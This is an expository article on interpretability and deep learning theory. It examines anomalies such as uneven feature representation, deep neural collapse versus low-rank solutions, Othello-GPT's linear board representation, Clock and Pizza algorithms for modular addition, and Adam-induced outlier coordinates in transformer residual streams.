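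Some larger networks seem to represent one concept in separate pieces. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) examines whether image models have a common direction for a concept that appears in very different forms, such as three as a handwritten digit, a number of objects or a hand gesture. Models trained on labelled images had consistent directions within each form but not across forms. Models similar to CLIP, which learns to match images with text, had more consistent directions across forms. These results suggest that fragmentation depends on how a model is trained, although the study did not test Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis.

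### Features learned equally well but represented unequally

Equally accurate networks can also differ in how strongly they represent each feature. For example, a network could store two independent features a and b, each either 1 or −1, as the activations (3a, b). Feature a accounts for 90 percent of the variance and b for 10 percent, yet the signs of the activations reveal both features perfectly.

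In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that training produces such imbalances. They gave small networks 32 binary inputs and trained them to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the networks were perfectly accurate on both, even on new examples.

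On average across ten seeds, the easy feature nevertheless explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. In one network, the two directions with the most variance separated the examples by the easy feature alone. A researcher who looked only at those directions might report that the hard feature was missing.

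Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the order of learning caused the gap by training some networks on the hard feature first. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can compute a hard feature in several ways and may represent intermediate steps more strongly than the result. When they counted the variance from every combination of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in the networks that had learned the hard feature first, but not in those that had learned both features together. Both the order of learning and the variety of possible computations therefore contributed to the gap.

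In the same experiments, features also tended to be represented more strongly if they were more common in the training data or came earlier in a transformer's output. A follow-up article, *Representation biases* (2025), cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. The size of a feature's representation is therefore a poor measure of how well the network has learned it.

### Predicting which solution training selects

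A framework that only identifies the best solution makes no prediction about these networks, because several solutions are equally good. To be testable, it has to predict which of them training will reach, or how often training will reach each one, given the initial weights, the learning rate and the order of the data.

For 256 features and 1,024 neurons, the formula for chance collisions predicts about 16 shared neurons per run. If the features fall into the available places at random, the number should vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the average over 20 runs should be between about 14 and 18. A single run with 20 shared neurons would be consistent with the prediction, but an average of 30 would contradict it, even if every network had the lowest possible loss.

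Kumar and colleagues' explanation would need a similar prediction, such as how many skulls a network must learn to draw before it represents symmetry once, or whether learning symmetric shapes first is enough. Researchers should state the prediction before training the networks. Otherwise, they could attribute any result to the order of learning.

Jermyn and colleagues came close to this procedure. They noticed that monosemantic neurons had negative biases, inferred that starting with negative biases would lead training towards such neurons, and tested the idea at several learning rates. It worked each time when the task was to recover the features, but not reliably when it was to compute absolute values. A rule about which solution training reaches may therefore hold for one task and fail for another, even when the networks have the same architecture.

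## Deep neural collapse: an anomaly with lower loss than the predicted structure

A network may also depart from a predicted structure because doing so lowers its loss. This happened with deep neural collapse, which theorists had proved optimal in simple cases. In 2024, some of them constructed a different structure with strictly lower loss, and gradient descent often found similar ones by itself.

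### What neural collapse predicts

Developers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the last layer's activations during this phase. The activations for each class shrink towards their mean. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. The output weights for each class line up with its mean, so the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

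*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) proposed a simplified model to explain why training ends there. Because a large network can place its training examples almost anywhere in its last hidden layer, the model leaves out the earlier layers and treats that layer's activations as numbers that training can adjust directly, along with the output weights.

In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) proved that this model has no bad local minima under cross-entropy loss with weight decay. The collapsed arrangements are the only global minima, and every other critical point is a saddle where the loss curves downwards in some direction.

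The theorem's model contains no inputs, so it can't represent how hard it is for a real network to separate the classes. If the theorem did apply to real networks, it would justify treating any deviation from the predicted structure as unfinished training. A network with unevenly spaced class means would either still be improving or be slowed near a saddle point, and more training should even out the spacing.

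### From one layer to several

Researchers also found collapse in earlier layers, although *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that it is weaker there. To study this, theorists extended the model to the last L layers of weights, with ReLUs between them. The activations H that enter the first of these layers are still free. Training minimizes

fit error + (λ/2) × (|H|² + |W₁|² + … + |W_L|²)

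where |W|² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This version has no offsets, so its collapsed class means are at right angles to one another. With K classes, they fill K dimensions in every layer.

In *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023), Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert proved that with two classes, only collapsed solutions are optimal at every depth, unless the penalty is so strong that setting everything to zero is at least as good. When they trained three-layer and six-layer versions of the model, gradient descent reached the optimal loss they had calculated.

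They also tested the assumption of free activations. They froze the layers of a collapsed model and attached them to an untrained image network. After training on two classes of photographs, the image network produced the activations that the frozen layers needed. They left the case of more than two classes open. At that point, a ten-class network that used only five dimensions in its middle layers might easily have looked badly trained.

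### Why depth favours fewer dimensions

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, showed that such a network can have the lower loss, because the penalty favours matrices of low rank. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, which measure how much it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions.

Suppose m matrices in a row must together stretch one direction by a factor s. The penalty is lowest if each matrix stretches it by s^(1/m), which adds s^(2/m) to the squared entries of each. Over all directions, the lowest possible penalty is

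(λ/2) × m × Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/m)

When m is large, s^(2/m) is close to 1 for any fixed s above zero, so the penalty depends mostly on how many directions are in use. Stretching one direction further then adds less to the penalty than using a second direction.

*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) compares two solutions in a network with cross-entropy loss and no ReLUs. With ten classes and one example of each, the collapsed solution might score the correct class 8 points above each of the other nine. The alternative arranges the classes in five pairs. The correct class scores 8, its partner −8 and the rest 0, so the correct class leads its partner by 16 and the others by 8, which fits the labels slightly better. Each pair shares one direction with opposite signs, like the antipodal code in the toy model of superposition.

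With three layers of weights plus the free activations, m is 4 and the penalty is 2λ times the sum of the square roots of the singular values. For λ = 0.001, the losses are:

| | Collapsed | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of the scores | Nine of 8 | Five of 16 |
| Sum of their square roots | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Penalty | 0.0509 | 0.0400 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Total loss | 0.0539 | 0.0427 |

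The paired solution's loss is 21 percent lower than the collapsed solution's. Rescaling the collapsed scores would barely reduce this difference, because a lead of 8 is already nearly optimal for them at this λ. When the two solutions have the same scale, the paired solution always has both a lower penalty and a lower cross-entropy, so its loss is lower even at the collapsed solution's best scale.

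With one layer of weights, m is 2 and the penalty depends on the plain sum of the singular values. That sum is 72 for the collapsed solution and 80 for the paired one, so the collapsed solution has the lower penalty, consistent with the earlier theorem. With two layers, the paired solution already has the lower penalty.

Garrod and Keating proved that, without ReLUs, collapse is never optimal when there are at least four classes and three layers, or six classes and two layers. This conflicts with a theorem that Hien Dang and colleagues published in 2023 for essentially the same model. Garrod and Keating traced the conflict to a step in the earlier proof that treats the singular values as free to vary, although a collapsed solution fixes their pattern. Anyone relying on that theorem would have dismissed a genuine counterexample as poor training. Checking the two losses in the table avoids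 this mistake and takes only a few minutes.

### Five points and ten lines

Squared error makes a low-rank solution harder to build. The correct output for each class is 1 in that class's position and 0 elsewhere, so ten classes need ten independent directions. In Súkeník and colleagues' construction, the middle layers use only five directions, and the last ReLU creates the other five.

We can picture the structure as five points with a line between every pair. Each of the ten lines stands for a class. In the middle layers, each neuron corresponds to a point and is active for the four classes whose lines meet there. Several neurons can correspond to the same point, but the layer still has rank five.

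In the last hidden layer, each neuron corresponds to a line and sums the activities of the five points, with weight −1 for the two ends of its line and +1 for the other three. The sum is negative for the neuron's own class, zero for the six classes whose lines share one end with it, and positive for the remaining three. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which raises the rank from five to ten. The output weights can then separate all the classes.

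Súkeník and colleagues proved that this type of construction has strictly lower loss than collapse with at least six classes and four layers, or ten classes and three layers, if each layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes. For ten classes and four layers, the formulas in their proof give a construction whose fit error and output-weight penalty together are no higher than those of collapse, and whose remaining penalty is 12 percent lower. With four or more layers, the construction's relative advantage grows with the number of classes.

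The construction is not always the best solution either, since training found similar solutions with slightly lower loss for six and 15 classes. But a single solution with lower loss than collapse is enough to refute the claim that collapse is optimal.

Súkeník and colleagues proved that in every optimal solution of the deep model, the last layer's activations still shrink to one point per class, as originally predicted. But the predicted even, perpendicular spacing of those points is no longer optimal.

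### When gradient descent finds each solution

Súkeník and colleagues trained the deep model and also image classifiers with several plain layers attached to the end. All the networks had ten classes, so collapse would use ten dimensions.

| Network | Dimensions used |
|---|---|
| Deep model with four layers | 5 to 8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, penalties similar to the model's | 5 to 6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary weight decay | 8 to 9 |
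| MNIST handwritten digits, ordinary weight decay | 5 to 7 |

The first two rows give the rank of the intermediate layers, and the last two give the rank of the third of five attached layers. In the first two settings, the training loss fell below the value for collapse. A few runs of the deep model and one run on the handwritten digits ended in the arrangement of points and lines.

Strong weight decay led to low-rank solutions, while very weak decay sometimes led to collapse. Narrow versions of the deep model usually reached low-rank solutions, but as width increased, they collapsed more often and so ended with higher loss. Extra width had the opposite effect in the teacher-student networks discussed earlier, where a few spare neurons helped training reach the best solution.

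In this model, therefore, if a wide network shows the predicted structure and a narrow one does not, the wide network is the one that was poorly optimized, which is the opposite of the usual diagnosis.

Garrod and Keating partly explain why training still ends in collapse. They proved that in the deep model without ReLUs, when the penalty is weak, some collapsed solutions are critical points where the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. Each is therefore a local minimum or a flat kind of saddle that is hard to leave. The one-layer model has no such traps, so one can argue that more training would fix any deviation there, but this argument fails once the model has enough layers and classes.

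They also compared how many weight settings produce each solution. With ten classes, as the network gets wider, the set of settings that give the collapsed scores approaches 1.8 times as many dimensions as the set that give the paired scores. Training may therefore be more likely to reach a collapsed solution. They acknowledge that this is only a heuristic, because a set with more dimensions need not attract more training runs. In their experiments, collapse did become more common as width increased and, in general, as the penalty weakened.

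### What the lower loss refutes

A better optimizer would not remove this anomaly, because minimizing the loss perfectly would lead away from collapse. A defender therefore cannot blame the optimizer, as they could after a failed search. The objective is the one theorists were already using to explain collapse, so the result does not depend on a changed task. Researchers built the alternative by hand, whereas the hand-built solution for the counting networks was the predicted one, and they calculated both losses exactly.

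This is the strongest kind of refutation, but it applies only to the claim that collapse is the best solution in the deep model. Many wide networks trained with weak weight decay still tend to collapse. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that when training finds deep collapse, it does so because of a bias in the optimization procedure, not because collapse is globally optimal.

The size of the advantage also depends on the penalty. In the worked comparison, the difference in loss is 0.011 at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.000001, with the scores rescaled to suit, it is only about 0.000015. The paired solution's loss is still about a fifth lower, but both losses are so small that other influences on training could easily determine which solution the network reaches. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary weight decay, the network used fewer than ten dimensions only when the decay was high.

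Garrod and Keating extended the result to cross-entropy with ReLUs, which is closer to practice, but their version requires at least ten classes and five layers, or more than 16 classes and four layers. They also assumed that a ReLU does not shrink the average of the class means relative to the differences between them, and this held in their experiments. For complete networks, the evidence that collapse is suboptimal comes from experiments rather than proof.

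Architecture may matter as well. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for ResNets and transformers, which have residual connections, while the deep model is a plain stack of layers. One possible reason is that a plain layer needs weights for each direction it passes on, whereas a residual connection needs none. The later result is consistent with the 2024 experiments, because the low-rank structure appeared in the plain layers attached to the image network.

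The proofs treat the weight penalty as part of the loss, but AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, so it does not minimize the same total. For a network trained with AdamW, a lower penalized loss is therefore not enough to predict which arrangement training will tend to produce. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) examines how these two ways of applying the penalty affect collapse, apparently for the first time.

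## Othello and modular addition: anomalies resolved by a better analysis

Researchers can also find an anomaly in a well-trained network because they looked for the wrong feature, as with the linear probe that misreads an antipodal code. A network trained on Othello moves seemed to contradict the linear representation hypothesis until researchers found a better description of the same weights. Networks trained on modular addition seemed to contradict the claim that networks trained on the same task converge on the same solution. Researchers have tried the same approach on these networks, with a less certain result.

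### A board that linear probes could not read

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line between two of the player's own, so it can change colours far across the board. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of the squares played, without the rules or the board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

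To find out whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons were wrong on only 1.7 percent at the network's best layer, compared with 25.4 percent on the untrained network.

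A powerful probe might compute the board state from information that the network never combines. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on that new board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, versus 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

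### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained weights but changed the probes' labels. Their probes classified each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table shows each kind of probe's error rate at its best layer, as a percentage of squares.

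| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4 |

The teams tested their probes on different games, which may be why their results for black and white differ. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for linear probes with the new labels.

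The original labels can hide a linear code. For example, suppose one number in the activations, s, is 1 if a square holds a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 if it holds an opponent's disc. Another number, t, is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| Player to move | Disc on the square | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
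| White | White | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe can read "mine" directly from s. To detect black discs, it would need a score us + vt + c that is positive in the two rows with a black disc and negative in the two with a white one. But the scores in each pair of rows add up to 2c, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of u, v and c works. Two ReLU neurons are enough, because ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one.

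The example also explains the size of the original error. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can still detect empty squares. Discs cover about 53 percent of the squares on average over a game, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be wrong on about 26.5 percent of squares. The linear probes for black and white did only somewhat better.

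*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how Nanda found the new labels. He noticed a neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another after odd moves, and to the same squares with the colors swapped after even moves. He then trained one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Each distinguished black from white almost perfectly, but the two probes were nearly negatives of each other, so a single linear probe trained on all moves could not find the pattern. Nanda suspects that the earlier nonlinear probes had combined "mine" with whose turn it was, as the two ReLU neurons do in the example.

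The reanalysis could have produced evidence against the linear framework. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted beforehand that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

### Testing the new labels by intervention

Changing the labels could be another case of defenders rescuing a framework by redefining its features, as Smith described. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem using the example of an imaginary neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance appears in Newton's law of gravity.

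The new labels therefore need support beyond a good probe score. Nanda and colleagues tested them by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square to the activations at each layer. They measured errors the same way Li and colleagues had.

| Average errors per position | No edit | Edit using the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
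| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both methods changed the predicted moves as intended, so a successful intervention doesn't by itself show that a description is right. The edits based on the nonlinear probe probably worked because they also moved the activations along the linear directions. The linear description is more convincing because simple addition gives the same control, and because the rules of Othello give a reason to expect it. If every disc changed colour and it were the other player's turn, the legal moves would be the same, so a network that predicts moves for both players can use one procedure for both.

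These results suggest that an anomaly reflects a fault in the analysis when a new description of the same trained weights removes it and correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Correct predictions are needed because redefining terms can also make an anomaly disappear. A defender who relabels the magnitude codes in small recurrent networks as linear would have to show that the linear description makes such predictions too.

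Even in Othello, the new description doesn't cover everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than they found the complete board. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The researchers suggest that the network also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty.

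### Adding numbers on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned, which later papers call the Clock.

The Clock places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. It then multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to find the point at the angle of their sum:

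cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer. It adds up these scores over five frequencies w, which makes the correct answer stand out more. To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed components from the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70 percent.

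On an ordinary clock with k = 1, 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). These angles are measured anticlockwise from the right, which doesn't affect the arithmetic. The formulas give (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30 degrees, the position of 1.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes another algorithm, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees. This is half the angle of the correct answer, so the network has to double it.

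Doubling the angle also works when the average lies on the opposite side of the centre. The average for 7 + 6 lies at 195 degrees, which doubles to 390 degrees, the same direction as 30. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre. The points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name Pizza.

Absolute values are enough to double the angle approximately. If the average is (x, y), the network can compute

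|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 10 + 3, these are 0.18 and 0.09, which give an angle of 27 degrees, closest to the position of 1. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues observed more complicated versions of this calculation in trained networks.

Pizza's score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

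The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre, so Pizza is less reliable when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the average is exactly at the centre, so it contains no information about the sum. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because inputs opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another.

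### Which algorithm a network learns

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant. Attention sets how strongly each input contributes to the next step. In a standard transformer, those strengths depend on the inputs, which makes multiplication possible, while constant attention only adds the inputs.

When each circle in the network with constant attention was isolated, Pizza's formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the outputs, and the Clock's explained about 75 percent. A second measure tracked how much the correct answer's score depended on the difference between the inputs, with low values meaning a strong dependence. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85, as expected if the first used Pizza and the second used the Clock.

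Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. Networks tended to learn the Pizza algorithm when their attention was mostly constant and the Clock algorithm when it was mostly learned. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width benefits the linear layers more than it benefits attention.

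Every network in this comparison had perfect validation accuracy, so there was no sign of an optimization failure. The result instead counted against universality, the claim that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal solutions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had studied that claim by building on the earlier analysis of modular addition.

The comparison also left out many networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clean circles in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the inputs. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. These networks may challenge universality more than the difference between Clock and Pizza does, because both of those algorithms start from circles.

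### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both algorithms are versions of a single one, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. With the ordinary theorem, you can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer on a 12-hour clock must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is on both lists.

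A set of numbers with the same remainder is a coset. The modulus 59 is prime, so the numbers can't be split in this way, but a wave can still divide them into what McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. At frequency 17, for example, the numbers 3, 10 and 17 are next to one another on the circle, so a neuron that responds strongly to one also responds strongly to the others. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and several together identify the correct one.

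They derived a formula for how many randomly chosen frequencies a network needs. For a modulus of 59, five are enough to give a 90 percent chance that the correct answer's score beats every other answer's by at least a tenth of the highest possible score, and for a modulus of 5,900, nine are enough. In trained Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks also tended to learn frequencies that matched those cosets.

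McCracken and colleagues also found that the input to a typical first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, is close to a sum of two waves:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are the neuron's phases, which shift the two waves. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted formulas of this kind usually left the accuracy at 100 percent. In the later layers of deeper transformers, the formulas also had to include waves in a + b.

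### Is the new description too loose?

The definition of an approximate coset allows any run of neighbouring positions on the circle, even one that includes every number. A wave is positive on one continuous stretch of its circle, so any neuron that follows a wave responds to an approximate coset. Saying that neurons respond to approximate cosets therefore adds little to the finding that they follow waves.

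McCracken and colleagues also say they first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus allowed it. They broadened the idea after finding that networks often learned only one frequency that matched an exact coset, alongside others that did not. The broader version may still be right, but the observations that prompted it can't also serve as an independent test of it.

The theory is testable, because its prediction about the number of frequencies could have failed. But this prediction applies equally to the Clock and Pizza, and McCracken and colleagues accept that different circuits can carry out their abstract algorithm. Their evidence therefore supports universality of the general strategy, which is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues had argued, that the detailed mechanisms differ.

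In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and examined the inputs to one group in each network. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed the disc expected from averaging. This claim is easier to refute, because a trained network whose first-layer inputs formed the Clock's circle would count against it.

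Across hundreds of newly trained networks, with either constant or learned attention, a neuron's two phases were usually nearly equal. The exception was a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its phases were not aligned, and its points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universality because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This again broadens the claim, though their theory does predict which phases produce which shape.

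Later work shows that multiplication isn't necessary even for outputs that look like the Clock's. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a proof that a network made of these two-wave neurons, with random, independent phases and suitable output weights, almost always gives the correct answer if it has enough neurons. The average score at one frequency can be calculated for independent phases and for equal ones:

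| Phases of each neuron | Average score for answer c |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.14 × cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Equal | 0.21 × \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos(w(a + b − c)) |

Apart from the constants, independent phases give the Clock formula and equal phases give the Pizza formula. A single family of neurons can therefore produce both patterns, so the unified description does more than rename them. For the same reason, researchers can't infer from the output formula alone that a network is multiplying.

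However, if the phases are nearly equal in both kinds of transformer, both should show Pizza's dependence on the difference between the inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this dependence in the first-layer neurons of the published Clock network. But the scores of 0.17 and 0.85 that Zhong and colleagues measured indicate a large difference in the outputs, so first-layer geometry can't be the whole explanation. The remaining 1 percent of the variance might also matter, since the size of a feature's representation doesn't reliably indicate its importance.

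*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how networks without attention learn and use these waves, so it does not settle what learned attention contributes. No independent team seems to have tested the unified description directly.

An intervention like those on Othello-GPT could help decide the matter. Researchers could replace a trained Clock network's attention with its average over all inputs and leave every other weight unchanged. If the network works by averaging, its accuracy and scores should stay about the same. If the accuracy collapses, learned attention does something essential that the shared disc does not capture.

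## Preferred directions in transformers, and tests for models too large to retrain

Training can also leave structure in a transformer that neither the task nor the architecture requires. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result back. The researcher Tim Dettmers found that in large language models, a few coordinates of the list hold values up to 20 times larger than the rest, although in theory no coordinate should differ from any other.

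### Why no coordinate should be special

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explained why this is an anomaly. A layer reads the residual stream x by multiplying it by a matrix A, and it writes by adding By, where y is whatever the layer has computed. Suppose we rotate the stream with a matrix R, so that x becomes Rx, and replace every A with ARᵀ and every B with RB. Because RᵀR leaves a vector unchanged, each layer still reads

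(ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax

The network computes the same function and has the same loss, but its coordinates are different. If nothing in training favours particular axes, features should point in random directions relative to them. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature's component along each one would typically be about 1/√1280, or 3 percent, of the feature's length.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced outliers on a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

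They also wanted a measure that did not depend on an arbitrary threshold, and chose kurtosis. For one token's activations, with mean μ across the coordinates, it is

average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

Features in random directions produce values that follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If one of 1,280 such values is 20 times the typical size, the kurtosis rises to about 74. Rotating the vector at random spreads the large value over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3 before a random rotation and almost exactly 3 after it.

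A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are unprivileged, because the features might follow a bell curve. Kurtosis values are also hard to compare between models of different widths, because when a single coordinate dominates, the kurtosis is close to the number of coordinates.

### Which part of training prefers the axes

One possible cause of the outliers was layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it and normally has a separate adjustable scale for every coordinate. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has one scale for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and the outliers remained.

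Another possible cause was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might gain by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model changed its loss by less than the variation between seeds. The researchers then trained two models with random rotations built into every read and write, one using the same rotation throughout and the other using a different one each time. Both reached the same loss as the ordinary model, within noise, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

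In the model with a single shared rotation, the outliers reappeared when the researchers looked at the activations in the layers' own coordinates. With independent rotations, only slight traces of them remained. The outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers use the same axes, and a network can perform equally well without them.

That left the optimizer. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Apart from a small constant, it then changes the weight by

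−η × m/√v

This calculation depends on the axes. On the first step, Adam in effect divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, so a gradient of (1, 0.1) produces a step along (1, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the gradient's entries to 0.78 and −0.64, so Adam steps along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Plain gradient descent moves along (1, 0.1) in both cases.

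Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached it by elimination and could not exclude some unidentified mechanism.

### Changing the optimizer

Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not scale each weight's update separately. They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but the extra steps are unlikely to explain the difference, because the outliers in the Adam run grew as training went on.

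*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer that changes Adam's axes but keeps its speed. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The table compares optimizers on a model with 130 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

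| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also scales each weight separately | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

At 1.4 billion parameters, their method lowered the kurtosis from 351.9 to 3.0 for all tokens after the first, while perplexity stayed at about 13.4.

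However, these networks also differed from ordinary ones in having a single normalization scale and a modified attention rule. A standard attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it. When none of them is useful, the head often puts most of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The modified rule lets the total fall close to zero.

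Without these changes, OrthoAdam did not remove the outliers. In the 130-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was 381 with a separate normalization scale for each coordinate and 323 with standard attention. The first result is expected, because separate scales break the symmetry in the architecture itself. The second is harder to explain, because the attention rule does not depend on the axes of the residual stream. It suggests some connection between attention sinks and outliers, which Kaul and colleagues describe as unrelated.

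It also shows a weakness of reasoning by elimination. Elhage and colleagues removed the separate scales while still using Adam, and the outliers remained. This proves that the scales are not necessary for outliers, but it doesn't rule out that they can cause them, because an effect with several sufficient causes remains when only one is removed.

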